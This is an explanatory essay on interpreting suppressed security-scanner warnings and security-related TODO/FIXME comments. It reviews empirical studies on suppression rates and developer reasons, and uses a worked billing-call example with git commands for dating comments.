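A `nosec` covers only one line, which limits how much it can hide by accident, but it could still hide a new finding on the billing call. Suppose the call originally had a ten-second timeout, so the missing certificate check was the only finding. A colleague later deletes the timeout because large invoices take too long to download. The missing timeout would be a second Bandit finding on that line, and the bare `nosec` would hide it too.

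### Whether the rates apply to security scanners

Only 39 of the 7,357 suppressions that Hu and colleagues counted (0.5%) concerned security. That count covers all 46 projects, while the 50.8% figure comes from the ten they studied in detail, and the paper does not give a separate rate for security. The most common useless suppressions concerned issues such as naming, missing members and broad exceptions.

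The rates of useless and unintended suppressions for `nosec` and `nosemgrep` probably differ from those for Pylint. A Pylint suppression usually names one kind of warning and becomes useless when that warning goes away, while a bare `nosec` stays in use as long as Bandit has any finding on its line. That should make useless suppressions rarer and unintended ones more common. However, most of the unintended suppressions in Pylint came from file-level comments, and `nosec` has no file-level form, which could make unintended suppressions less common.

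*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to filter out security scanners' false positives, cites the 50.8% figure in a passage on how developers silence security tools, but doesn't mention that the suppressions were for Pylint. A reader could easily mistake the figure for a measurement of security suppressions.

There appears to be no published study that re-runs Bandit, Semgrep or another security scanner with suppressions disabled across many projects and counts how many suppression comments are useless or unintended. Someone judging a single line can do without that rate, because scanning the code with suppressions enabled and then disabled shows what the comment hides. The rate would be more useful to someone deciding whether to audit several hundred comments.

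*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), the closest large study of suppressions in code, covers 1,425 Java projects that use FindBugs or SpotBugs. Security rules are a small part of its data. For example, annotations for the Find Security Bugs add-on appeared in only six projects. The researchers searched only the text of each project's latest version, so they could not track suppressions over time and did not test whether each annotation still hid a finding. Of 2,943 suppressed rules, 87% were suppressed across a whole method or class. If broad scope has the same effect in Java as in the Pylint projects, these annotations could easily hide later findings.

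Outside source code, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in certain circumstances. One rule watches for programs that read the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, because attackers steal passwords this way. In 2021 a maintainer added one line to a list to exempt another Windows program from this rule.

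Over nine years, the maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection to cover a particular attack method, so maintainers do not seem to have given these riskier exclusions more attention. The researchers point out that someone has the job of adding an exclusion when false alarms arrive, but no one has the job of removing it, which requires knowing why it was added.

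An exclusion that remains in force may still be justified, so these figures do not show how many exclusions are useless or hide things by accident. They also concern rules for reading logs, which change for different reasons than programs do. But they are evidence against the assumption that people revisit their suppressions more often when the subject is security.

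## Finding out why a warning was silenced

Running Bandit with and without `--ignore-nosec` shows which findings the comment on the billing call hides, but not why anyone wanted to hide them. To learn why, a reader has to find something written at the time or ask whoever added the comment.

### Where people leave their reasons

The first place to look is the marker itself, including the justification field if the tool has one. If there is nothing there, the next place is the message of the commit that added the marker. Git can list the commits that changed particular lines:

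```
git log -L 42,43:billing/invoices.py
```

For the billing call, the message might be "Skip cert check until ops installs the internal certificate, see BILL-212". That gives the reason for skipping the check, the condition for restoring it and a ticket to look up. The message might instead be "fix lint", where "lint" means warnings from a code checker.

A commit message like "Fix lint" may not be the only record of why a warning was suppressed. In the commits that Hu and colleagues examined, developers who added suppressions along with new code nearly always (16 of 17 cases) put them in a separate commit and merged it with the rest later. The explanation may therefore be in the pull request, the page where a team discusses a proposed change before merging it, or in an issue that the pull request links to.

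Some teams record their reasons in the scanner's dashboard instead. Coverity, a commercial analyser, lets developers classify an alert as "False Positive" or as "Intentional", which means that the alert is correct but the developer wrote the code that way on purpose. Both get the status "Dismissed", so a reader who sees only the status can't tell them apart. Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, studied five large open-source projects that use Coverity. Developers had updated the record for between 15.2% of alerts (in Linux) and 56.5% (in oVirt-engine, which manages virtual machines). Coverity also marks an alert as "Fixed" when it stops detecting it, which can happen because somebody silenced the alert with a comment without repairing the code.

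It is hard to say how often suppressions come with no stated reason. The best indication is the trouble Hu and colleagues had finding reasons. They first searched commit messages for words such as "warning" and "suppress", but many of the 2,925 commits they found gave no reason. They then narrowed the search to 116 commits that added or removed suppressions and had "lint" in the message. From these they took 23 commits, which added 113 suppressions, and read the code changes, the messages and any related pull requests or issues. Where they found no written reason, they reproduced the warning and tried to infer the reason from the code.

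Even so, the researchers could explain only 77 of the 113 suppressions. The share with a written reason is probably lower, because the 77 include reasons that the researchers inferred. They also wrote to the 35 developers behind the 116 commits who had public contact details, and 11 replied. One reply was about a commit that the researchers had already interpreted, and it agreed with their explanation, which is encouraging but is only one case.

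### The reasons behind 446 warnings

Hu and colleagues found that false positives were the largest category of silenced findings, at 34.4%, but almost two thirds of cases had some other explanation or none. Many readers will still assume that a silenced finding was a false positive, since false positives are the most common complaint in the papers that Wadhams and colleagues reviewed.

The paper's figures combine two very different groups. The first is 206 Python warnings, from the 23 commits and the developers' replies. The second is 240 warnings that university students had left in 30 Java and JavaScript projects, with a written justification for each decision. Two of the researchers read all the explanations independently and grouped them into categories. The table below totals 459 because some warnings had more than one reason. The Python column is calculated from the paper's counts.

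| Reason | All cases (459) | Python only (206) | Did someone knowingly leave a correct warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 34.4% | 30.6% | No, the warning was wrong |
| Poor configuration of the tool | 21.1% | 0% | Not really: the warning followed from unsuitable settings |
| Team prefers its own conventions | 16.1% | 35.4% | Yes, as a matter of style |
| High effort, low importance | 7.4% | 12.6% | Yes |
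| Misleading message | 6.8% | 5.8% | No, the developer misunderstood a correct warning |
| Fault in third-party code | 6.1% | 4.4% | Yes, in code that the developer could not easily change |
| Work in progress | 3.3% | 0.5% | Yes, for the time being |
| Unknown | 4.8% | 10.7% | Unknown |

Hu and colleagues attribute 26.8% of cases to "developer decision", a category that covers conventions, high effort and work in progress. In these cases the developers understood the warning, agreed with it and decided not to act on it. If faults in third-party code are included, people knowingly left a correct warning in place in about a third of cases.

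Most of that third has little bearing on insecure code. The biggest part is custom conventions, as when a developer keeps the name `getvalue()` because an external library uses the same one. Security findings have no real equivalent to this kind of preference. The closest parallels to knowingly leaving a weakness in place are high effort and work in progress, which together make up 10.7% of all cases. Even in these two categories, the stakes were low. One example of high effort is missing documentation for 21 Python methods that the developers thought were clear enough without it. These methods may account for most of the 26 Python cases.

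Misleading messages are a small category but worrying for security. When JavaScript code called a constructor, a function that creates an object, without the keyword `new`, the tool correctly warned about it. But the message suggested renaming the constructor and did not mention the missing keyword, so the warning looked mistaken. A developer who saw this message could write "false positive" beside a real fault and sincerely believe it.

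The student projects also affect the totals considerably. All 97 cases of poor configuration came from them, as did 14 of the 15 cases of work in progress. Another 51 cases, nearly a third of all the false positives, came from PMD, one of the checkers the students used. Its parser could not handle the JavaScript keywords `async` and `await`, so PMD reported necessary blocks of code as unnecessary. The course also encouraged students to fix every warning except the "truly unuseful" ones and to justify any they left, so a student who had run out of time had a good reason to describe the warning as useless.

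In the Python cases alone, developer decisions outnumbered false positives 100 to 63. The headline result that false positives are the main reason for suppressing warnings therefore depends on including the students.

### A study that found far fewer false positives

Liargkovas and colleagues sampled suppressions from 1,425 Java projects and classified only 5% of those from configuration files and 4% of those from code annotations as false positives. Only 168 of the projects had suppressions in a configuration file, and only 91 had them in annotations. The samples covered 368 of the 8,298 rules silenced in configuration files and 340 of the 2,943 silenced in annotations, for a margin of error of about five percentage points.

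Two of the researchers examined each silenced rule and the code it applied to, and independently labelled the purpose of each suppression. They agreed on 311 of the 368 configuration entries and 310 of the 340 annotations, and discussed the rest.

| Category | Configuration entries (368) | Annotations (340) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| Technical debt, easy to fix | 53 (14%) | 96 (28%) |
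| Technical debt, needs major rework | 48 (13%) | 20 (6%) |
| Tool made a wrong assumption | 148 (40%) | 115 (34%) |
| Test code | 25 (7%) | 55 (16%) |
| Outside the scope of the analysis | 77 (21%) | 39 (11%) |

Technical debt accounts for 27% of the configuration entries and 34% of the annotations. (The paper gives the total for annotations as 101, but its two parts add up to 116, which fits the 34%. One passage also gives the false positive rate as 13%, which matches neither sample.) Liargkovas and colleagues define debt as correct warnings that developers ignored because they lacked time or money or did not understand the problem, so the 34% is not the share of annotations written by developers who knew they were leaving a fault in place. Still, most of the debt behind annotations would have been easy to fix.

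Much of the gap between 34.4% and 4% comes from how the researchers defined their categories. Liargkovas and colleagues reserve "false positive" for cases where the tool misidentified the code. If the tool identified a pattern correctly but the pattern was harmless there, they call it a wrong assumption. Hu and colleagues divide the cases differently. For example, PMD treated tests written with Espresso, an Android testing framework, as ordinary JUnit tests and issued warnings about them. Hu and colleagues count this as a false positive, but it could just as well be a wrong assumption about test code. Adding false positives and wrong assumptions together raises Liargkovas and colleagues' figures to 45% for configuration entries and 38% for annotations, which is not far from 34.4%. The match is only rough, because "wrong assumption" also covers cases where the suggested fix took more effort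 than it was worth, and Hu and colleagues would probably have classed some of those as high effort.

The tools and the samples also differ. SpotBugs analyzes compiled Java, so it would not make the parsing mistake that produced 51 of the students' false positives. Hu and colleagues counted warnings, so a developer who silenced 20 warnings for one reason added 20 cases to their data. Liargkovas and colleagues counted rules, so one annotation that switched off a whole family of rules could appear many times in theirs.

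The studies also differ in who gave the reasons. Some of the reasons in Hu and colleagues' study came from the developers and students who had made the decisions, while all of those in Liargkovas and colleagues' study came from researchers looking at other people's code. Developers may flatter themselves when they explain why they did not fix something, and outsiders may mistake a good reason for neglect. The high agreement between the two labellers shows that outsiders can apply the same categories consistently, but not that the developers would have given the same answers.

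### Reasons for leaving security findings

Neither study reports why developers silenced security findings in particular. Liargkovas and colleagues found that security rules made up only 4% of the silenced rules in configuration files, which they take as a sign that developers treat security warnings more seriously. But the share could also be low because the tools raised few security warnings.

*Characterizing Static Analysis Alerts for Terraform Manifests*, by Hu, Bu and colleagues, does include a small survey about findings of this kind. Ten engineers at one company answered questions about findings that Checkov had raised in the company's files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers and storage from written descriptions. Nine were willing to fix findings about missing logs, but five were unwilling to fix findings that called for copying stored data to a second region, or for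 controlling access through single sign-on rather than user accounts defined in Amazon's cloud. Two of the engineers said they thought the findings were valuable but had no authority to change how the company handled logins or copied data.

Neither of the larger studies has a category for this, though faults in third-party code come close. If an engineer in that position added a skip comment to get a change merged, the comment would not mean that the finding was false. It also would not mean that the company had accepted the risk, because someone without the authority to change the login system probably lacks the authority to accept its weaknesses. The survey recorded willingness to fix as yes or no, so it does not show how often engineers suppress findings for this reason. One of the researchers also checked all 74 of the company's Checkov findings and reported no false positives, but the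 check seems to have covered only whether each finding matched something in the files, not whether an attacker could exploit it.

That distinction matters because a security scanner can describe the code correctly and still be wrong about the danger. For *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities. They reviewed 500 false positives, 50 from each of the ten rules that produced the most. In most cases the rule had matched the pattern it was designed to find, but something else in the program or its surroundings made the pattern harmless.

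In 36.6% of the 500 cases, CodeQL had missed a check or a constraint that made an attack impossible. In Apache Jena, a database program, CodeQL reported that text from a web request could determine which folder the program deleted. The program first checks that the text is the name of a registered dataset, so an attacker can't use it to delete an arbitrary folder. A reader can verify this kind of reason from the code alone.

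The next two groups depend more on circumstances. In 29.4% of cases, the code ran where an attacker could not reach it, such as in a test or an offline tool. In 27.6%, CodeQL had misjudged who could control a value or see the output. In Apache Kylin, a data analysis program, a value from a web request influences where the program copies a file, as CodeQL reported, but only administrators can make that request. Sajadi and colleagues call this a false positive because they do not count administrators as attackers. A company that worries about stolen administrator accounts might call the same finding a real weakness and fix it or accept the risk. The remaining 6.4% were mostly errors about whether a program releases its locks.

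None of the ten rules concerns certificate checks, and these are false positives that researchers found, not findings that developers had silenced. But the billing call presents the same difficulty. Bandit correctly reports that `verify=False` turns off the check, so anyone who calls the finding a false positive must be relying on another fact, such as the server being a test machine. A justification that says only "false positive" omits that fact, so a later reader can't check whether it is true.

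"It's only test code" is probably the most believable reason for silencing a warning. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the CodeQL rules to recognise the harmless patterns automatically, and one change dropped findings in files that looked like tests, examples or generated code. The rewritten rules removed 409 of the 500 false positives, but also 7 of the 56 results that pointed to known vulnerabilities. The filter for non-production code caused some of these losses. A file path with "test" in it is therefore a reason to check how the program uses the file, but not enough to dismiss a finding.

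A later version of the scanner can support a claim that a finding was false. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a paper about an AI system that repairs code-checker warnings, gives an example in which SonarQube reported an unused field in a Java class. Deleting the field, as SonarQube's documentation advised, would have broken the program. SonarQube 10.6 added special treatment for this case. If a newer version no longer reports a finding on unchanged code, the release notes may show whether the vendor corrected the rule or only renamed it.

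### One comment for a false alarm and a postponed repair

*Checkov Terraform vulnerability scanning*, published by the code-search company Sourcegraph, gives the company's rules for silencing Checkov findings. A finding normally blocks an engineer's change until somebody resolves or skips it. The engineer may add the same kind of skip comment whether the finding is a false positive or a real problem that would "take too long to resolve given business needs".

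The difference between the two is supposed to appear elsewhere. Engineers who add a skip must tag the security team, which assesses whether the finding is valid. If it is valid and nobody has time to fix it, the security team records a vulnerability of the appropriate severity and follows the company's process for fixing it. If it is not valid, the team makes sure the comment explains why. During an emergency, the team approves the skip immediately and assesses the finding afterwards.

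This process is sensible, but a reader who has only the code could easily misunderstand the resulting comments. The instructions require a clear explanation in the comment only when the finding is invalid. For a real weakness, the important record is in the vulnerability tracker, which an outside reader probably can't see. An unexplained skip comment in Sourcegraph's files could therefore mark a real weakness that the security team knows about and plans to fix. It could equally be left over from an emergency, or come from an engineer who never tagged the team.

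Sourcegraph also admits that it skips some checks across whole repositories for undocumented reasons. Its security engineers keep a partial list of these checks, with plans for fixing the underlying problems. So the reason can be missing even when a company has a written procedure and a security team that reviews each request.

### When the search turns up nothing

Even if the billing call had no TODO, the commit message was "fix lint" and the pull request had no discussion, the bare `nosec` would still be better evidence of awareness than a warning that nobody had fixed. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) is a dataset that includes warnings developers left alone. According to its description, those developers may never have known about the warnings, particularly if they did not use the tools that produced them. Whether a person or a coding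 agent added the `nosec`, it was most likely a response to a finding.

But a programmer can want a warning to go away without having judged whether it is true. In *Challenges with Responding to Static Analysis Tool Alerts* (2019), Imtiaz, Rahman and colleagues analysed 280 questions about these alerts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The most common question was how to ignore or filter alerts, and the second was how to confirm a suspected false positive. Some who asked how to ignore an alert had no doubt examined it first.

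The published percentages can't show why a particular warning was silenced either. A reader would guess from Hu and colleagues' overall figures that the warning was a false positive, but from their Python cases alone that a developer had agreed with it and left the code as it was. Both guesses would rest on data mostly about naming, documentation and style. In their ten Python projects, 50.8% of the suppressions hid no warning, so even a reason that was sound when it was written may no longer apply to the code.

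For the billing call, the reader could say that somebody silenced Bandit on a line that accepts any certificate, name the commit that did it, and report that neither the commit nor the pull request includes a reason. The reader couldn't conclude that there was no reason, because it may be in a private tracker, an old chat or a developer's memory. If whoever made the commit still works at the company, asking them is quicker than reading further, although only 11 of the 35 developers Hu and colleagues contacted replied.

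## Reading TODO and FIXME comments that mention security

The other comment on the billing call, `# TODO: re-enable cert check later`, is more informative than the bare `nosec`. Its author named the defect (the certificate check is off) and implied a repair (turn it back on). "Re-enable" also suggests that the check was once on. If so, the version history should contain a commit that added `verify=False`, and perhaps the reason. If the call had `verify=False` from the start, whoever wrote it may have copied the TODO from elsewhere along with the code.

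Someone who writes TODO or FIXME admits that the code falls short of what they wanted, whereas a programmer can suppress a finding without admitting any fault, because the finding may be false. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) treats TODO and FIXME comments as signals of where a program is likely to need maintenance. But developers often change code without updating the comment beside it, so a reader should first check that the defect is still there. For the billing call, it is enough to check that the code still contains `verify=False`.

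The CWE catalogue has an entry for these comments, CWE-546, "Suspicious Comment". According to MITRE, many comments with words such as BUG, HACK, FIXME or TODO indicate missing security functions or checks. Some scanners also report these comments. GitHub's *FIXME comment* describes a CodeQL rule for C and C++ that does this, with severity "recommendation" and precision "very high". The precision rating refers to how accurately the rule identifies FIXME comments, not to whether the code beside them is insecure.

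### What the wording admits

The published examples fall roughly into five kinds.

| Kind of comment | Example | What the author admits | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | `TODO: Validate port as numeric` | The program accepts input that it should test | Whether a check exists now, here or earlier in the program |
| Temporary workaround | `TODO: temporary insecure rule` | The code is insecure and was not meant to stay | Whether the workaround is still in force |
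| Condition to wait for | `TODO: Use the real values once the openssl constants are used` | The repair depends on something else | Whether the condition has come true |
| Doubt | `probably a bug` | The author suspects a fault | Whether there is a fault at all |
| Warning to colleagues | `XXX - page_mkwrite gets called every time the page is dirtied` | The code has a trap, and perhaps a fault | Whether the code already deals with it |

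A missing check is the easiest kind to verify. The port example, from *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues, 2024), names both the input and the test. A reader can look for the test in this function and its callers, since another programmer may have added it there. If nobody did, the gap matters to security only if an outsider can choose the port.

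The temporary rule comes from *IntelliSA* (2026), a paper about scanning server configuration files. It classes suspicious comments as "security smells", patterns that hint at a weakness and call for a closer look. Here the comment's author admitted that the rule was insecure, which is very clear evidence of awareness. Calling the rule "temporary" only predicts that it will be removed, though, and workarounds can stay for years.

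*Wait For It* (2019) uses the term "on-hold" debt for comments about work that must wait for a condition. If the project in the example now uses the constants from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but the placeholder values are still there, the repair is overdue. The "later" in the billing call's comment isn't a condition that a reader could check.

Comments that express doubt are weaker evidence of a deliberate choice. *Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debts with Jitterbug* (2020) lists some that Potdar and Shihab found in four large open-source projects, including "probably a bug" and "hope everything will work". Whoever wrote these was worried but may not have known what was wrong, so if the code turns out to have a security hole, they didn't necessarily choose to leave it open.

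The warning about `page_mkwrite` could easily be misread. It continues that "we need to clear" certain markers to keep track of disk space, which may be a reminder of work that nobody has done or an explanation of what the next few lines do. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues classified it as an admission that the program fails to release memory, but a reader has to look at the function to tell which reading is right.

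A vague comment may be explained more fully in a pull request. *Automatic Identification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt from Four Different Sources* (2022) describes a case from Superset, a data exploration tool. Developers discussed how to improve some code in a pull request, postponed the work, and left the comment "Need better logic for this". A reader who saw only the comment couldn't tell what was wrong with the logic.

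### Security words in comments about something else

The obvious way to find these comments in a large project is to search for words related to security. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried this in a 2024 study, using 8,812 items that earlier researchers had labelled as self-admitted technical debt. They searched for 288 terms, such as "leak" and "thread-safe", and got 546 matches. Two members of the team then read every match and judged that 201 could indicate a security flaw.

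| Source | Debt items | Keyword matches | Judged security-related | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 4,071 | 180 | 29 | 16% |
| Commit messages | 747 | 45 | 33 | 73% |
| Issue reports | 3,276 | 284 | 123 | 43% |
| Pull requests | 718 | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| Total | 8,812 | 546 | 201 | 37% |

The search worked far worse on code comments than on anything else. Five out of six matches in comments were unrelated to security. Many false matches came from the words "hack" and "hash". In "Hack to allow external control", for example, "hack" means an inelegant fix. HACK is also a standard tag for technical debt, so a list of security terms that includes it is bound to match ordinary debt.

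Mock, Melegati and colleagues (2024) started from the same 288 terms for *MADE-WIC*, a large collection of C and C++ functions with their comments. The team kept 89 after three members reviewed the results by hand.

A keyword search also misses real admissions, so finding nothing is poor evidence that the developers made none. The TODO on the billing call, for example, contains neither "security" nor "vulnerability". The method used to recognise debt comments also makes a large difference. Mock and colleagues compared a list of 64 phrases with a search for the four tags TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK. Depending on the project, the two methods agreed on between 0% and 68% of the functions.

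The 201 items that passed the manual check in the 2024 study vary a lot in quality. The researchers could not match 69 of them to a CWE type because they were too vague, such as a pull request remark that the original logic "looks not safe". In at least one item, a developer explains that an odd-looking prefix in a server's response is a deliberate defence against an attack. Anyone who mistook this for an admission of insecurity and removed the prefix would make the program less secure.

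The more specific items covered 25 types of weakness according to the paper's results, or 26 according to its description of the method. Eight of these types were on MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. The most common were race conditions, with 34 items, and errors in handling memory bounds, with 31. These counts include commit messages, issues and pull requests, so they are weak evidence about the 29 code comments.

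### How often trained readers disagree

The 2024 study gives "Memory leak from the main thread on shutdown" as an example for the memory category. A memory leak occurs when a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. An attacker may have nothing to gain from a leak that happens only as the program closes, so security specialists could reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

Both studies measured such disagreement with Cohen's kappa. Two people who label items at random will still agree some of the time, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

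```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the 2024 study, kappa was 0.65, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

It was much lower in the 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. They used the part of MADE-WIC drawn from ten C and C++ projects, including Linux, Android and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. In this part, 3,279 functions carried debt comments. A search for the same 288 terms in the comments directly above the functions gave 361 candidates. Two researchers with experience in software security judged each one independently, with a kappa of 0.34, or "fair". They then discussed every disagreement and settled on 135 comments.

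A kappa of 0.34 implies that the raters disagreed on roughly 110 of the 361 comments, assuming each accepted 37% of the candidates, the share that survived in the end. At that rate, they would agree by chance on about 53% of the comments, both accepting 14% (0.37 × 0.37) and both rejecting 39%. The kappa then corresponds to actual agreement on about 69%. The same calculation for the 2024 study gives around 90 disputed items out of 546.

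The raters in 2026 probably had the harder job because they worked only with code comments. Just over half of the 546 matches in 2024 came from issue reports, where people usually have room to explain themselves. A kappa of 0.34 is a reason not to treat it as obvious that a single TODO is about security, since a competent colleague may well read the same words as a note about reliability or unfinished features.

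The raters judged whether a comment could indicate a flaw, so the 135 comments are not confirmed weaknesses. In their 2024 paper, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that somebody still has to check whether such admissions refer to vulnerable code.

### When a scanner flags the same function

In the 2026 study, the researchers ran three scanners on the functions associated with the 135 comments. Together, the scanners flagged 114 of them (84%).

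Nearly all of that came from one tool, a set of research rules that Russo and colleagues built by turning CWE descriptions into code patterns. It flagged 113 functions. Flawfinder, which looks for calls to 222 functions known to be risky, flagged 24, but only one that the research rules had missed. Semgrep flagged nothing beside any of the 135 comments. The researchers ran the tools with default settings on functions separated from the rest of the program, which may have put Semgrep at a disadvantage.

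Whether 113 is a lot depends on how often the research rules flag any function. The rules flagged 38,214 of the 144,358 functions in that part of MADE-WIC, or 26%, according to Mock and colleagues' published counts. So functions with a security-related debt comment were about three times as likely to be flagged as functions in general. This is some evidence that the comments appear near suspicious code, but functions that need such comments are probably longer and more complicated, which gives the rules more to match.

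The rules also flag code very readily. They flagged 62% of the functions from FFmpeg, a program for converting audio and video, while the original dataset labelled 6% as vulnerable. Missing labels could explain part of the gap, since projects often fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, but probably not most of it.

The same caution applies to an earlier result from Chromium. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, Russo and colleagues found in 2022 that more than 55% of the debt comments they examined belonged to insecure code, with 14 types of weakness. The comments did not have to mention security. The figure depends on the reliability of the rules used to detect weaknesses, and it predates a check of those rules by Mock and colleagues, a team that included Russo. They checked one flagged function for each of 31 rules, then dropped ten of the rules and adjusted six. The 55% also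 counts any weakness the rules found in the code beside a comment, which may not be the weakness the comment was about.

For example, if Bandit had its timeout test (B113) but no certificate test, it would still flag the billing call. A count like the ones above would then record a match between the TODO and the scanner, even though the finding would be about a program that might wait forever and the TODO is about a server that might be an impostor.

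For the 2026 study, the researchers compared the types of weakness described in the comments with those the tools reported. They could assign CWE types to 115 of the 135 comments. Where the tools also reported a type, the researchers paired every type from the comment with every type from the tools, and two of them judged whether the types in each pair were related. Of 147 unique pairs, they judged 85.71% unrelated and only 6.42% closely related, and could not agree on 8.16%. (These percentages add up to slightly more than 100%; nine of 147 pairs would be 6.12%, not 6.42%.) In one unrelated pair, the comment concerned a race condition and the tool reported a mistake in the order of arithmetic or logical operations.

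The 6.42% is a share of pairs, not of comments that a scanner confirmed. If the tools reported the right weakness for a comment along with four others, only one of its five pairs would be related, even though a tool had found the flaw. The share of confirmed comments could therefore be higher. But with 85.71% of pairs unrelated, a reader can't assume that a finding near a TODO is about the same thing, and has to compare what the tool reported with what the author wrote.

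### Flaws that scanners miss

No tool flagged the functions belonging to the other 21 comments. The problems developers admit to in those comments include race conditions, resource leaks and a checksum that the program does not verify. Race conditions are hard to detect with a scanner because they depend on which parts of a program run at the same time, which a tool that only reads the code often can't determine.

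Scanners also have trouble detecting missing functionality. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) gives an example from ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams, in which a developer notes that a class only partly supports the Undo command. Every line of the class could be correct, and a scanner has no record of what the developers planned to build. Likewise, a scanner may not detect that a permission check is missing, so a lack of warnings is no reason to dismiss a TODO that mentions the check.

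However, nobody has shown that all 21 comments describe real flaws. Raters judged them in the same way as the other comments, with the same low initial agreement. Such a comment gives the reader a specific question to investigate, for example whether two processes can open this file at once, and the reader may need to run the program to answer it.

Developers may also know about a weakness without mentioning it in a code comment. Of the 201 security-related items in the 2024 study, 123 came from issue reports and only 29 from code comments. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* likewise found that developers admitted most debt in issues, ahead of comments and commit messages. Anyone checking whether a team knew about a weakness should search its issue tracker as well as its code.

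### Why developers write these comments

For the 2024 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also surveyed 222 people who had worked on open-source projects. Of these, 89.6% had mentioned a security problem in a comment, commit message, issue or pull request, although a third of all respondents did so only rarely.

When asked in their own words what else motivated them, 51 respondents mentioned helping colleagues to find and fix weak spots, and 40 wanted to encourage others to take security seriously. Only 10 described the notes as reminders to themselves. The survey covered all four places together, so the balance may be different for code comments. But the answers weaken the common assumption that the author of a TODO meant to come back and make the repair, since many may have hoped that somebody else would.

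A comment may not have been the author's own idea either. The 2024 paper cites a study by Kashiwa and colleagues of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source projects. They found that developers introduced between 28% and 48% of debt comments during code review. The review discussion for such a comment may show that at least two people knew about the problem, and perhaps that they agreed to leave it temporarily.

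Respondents split evenly on whether these notes create risks for the software. In the free-text answers, 131 worried that attackers could use the notes to find weaknesses, and 38 worried that an inaccurate note could give false reassurance or lead people to look for problems that don't exist. Developers who worry about attackers have a good reason not to admit a weakness in public code.

### Whether a comment can show that a risk was accepted

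In the 2026 survey of 72 practitioners, about 58% said they used these notes at least sometimes to supplement a scanner's output. None said they never did, though the shares given in the paper add up to only 67%. Nearly all (98.6%) thought the notes helped them understand what type of weakness a scanner had found. Fewer thought the notes explained how an attacker might exploit it, and 26.4% tended to disagree.

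One participant claimed that TODO and FIXME comments about security reveal an accepted risk. Another wrote that they help to answer "why has it not been fixed yet?", which a scanner can't do. If that is right, a reader could often tell from the comment whether the risk was accepted or the repair was postponed.

But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked people for their opinions and did not test how well they read comments. A test would have readers guess a team's decision from the comment alone and check their guesses against a record of the actual decision, which neither of the two studies did. Even the participants' preference for comments over scanners was mostly slight. The survey compared comments with scanners for understanding and for fixing five types of weakness, and only one of the ten comparisons, about fixing race conditions, showed a statistically significant difference.

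The answers about motives give the claim little support. The 2024 study identified nine motives for writing about security problems, and none was to record a decision to accept a risk. The closest was compliance with regulations and standards, which 17 people mentioned.

The published comments also don't look much like records of decisions. In the example that comes closest to weighing a risk, a developer writes that the program could send more data over the network to detect failures better, which is "arguably worth it to avoid data corruption". That is an argument for making the change, and the comment doesn't show whether anyone decided against it.

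A later decision can also make a comment out of date. The security lead may have accepted the risk on the billing call a week after somebody wrote the TODO, and that wouldn't have required anyone to edit the comment.

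## Telling a postponed repair from a forgotten one

The word "later" in the TODO on the billing call would read the same a week or ten years after somebody wrote it. A repair is postponed if someone still means to make it, and forgotten if nobody is keeping track of it any more. To tell which it is, a reader usually has to check the version history, the issue tracker and the current state of whatever the repair was waiting for.

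Suppose the billing call has the following history. All the dates and events are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | A developer adds the call, with `verify=False` and the TODO, to `client.py`. The commit message is "Skip cert check until ops installs the internal certificate, see BILL-212" |
| 2 May 2023 | The operations team installs the certificate and closes BILL-212 as done |
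| 9 September 2024 | A colleague runs an automatic formatter, which changes the indentation of every file |
| 20 January 2025 | Another colleague moves the billing code from `client.py` to a new file, `billing/invoices.py` |
| 3 June 2025 | Someone adds `# nosec` to the call, with the message "fix lint" |
| 1 October 2026 | The reader opens the file |

### Dating the comment

Git's `blame` command shows the last commit that changed each line. Here it would date the TODO to January 2025, when the code moved, and the call to June 2025, when it gained its `nosec`. Neither is the date on which somebody turned off the certificate check. A reader can get closer with the second and third of these commands:

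```
git blame -L 42,43 billing/invoices.py
git blame -w -C10 -L 42,43 billing/invoices.py
git log --reverse -S "re-enable cert check"
```

In the second command, `-w` ignores changes in spacing, including the formatter's. `-C` looks for lines that came from another file changed in the same commit. By default it disregards passages with fewer than 40 letters and digits. The TODO has 26, so the command lowers the limit to `10`. It now dates the TODO to 14 March 2023. If the formatter had done more than change spacing, for example by splitting the call over several lines, the reader could skip the formatting commit by adding `--ignore-rev` and the commit's identifier.

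The call still shows June 2025, because adding `nosec` changed that line. `git log -L` shows what the line looked like before then, but it stops at January 2025, where the new file begins. The third command avoids this problem by searching for a phrase instead of tracing a line. It lists the commits that changed how often the phrase appears in a file, oldest first, so the first result is the commit that introduced the TODO.

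The TODO is therefore three and a half years old, about twice as old as it appears in plain `blame` output. The dates also show that it was already two years old when someone added the `nosec` to the line directly below it. That person probably saw the TODO, which is about the same problem.

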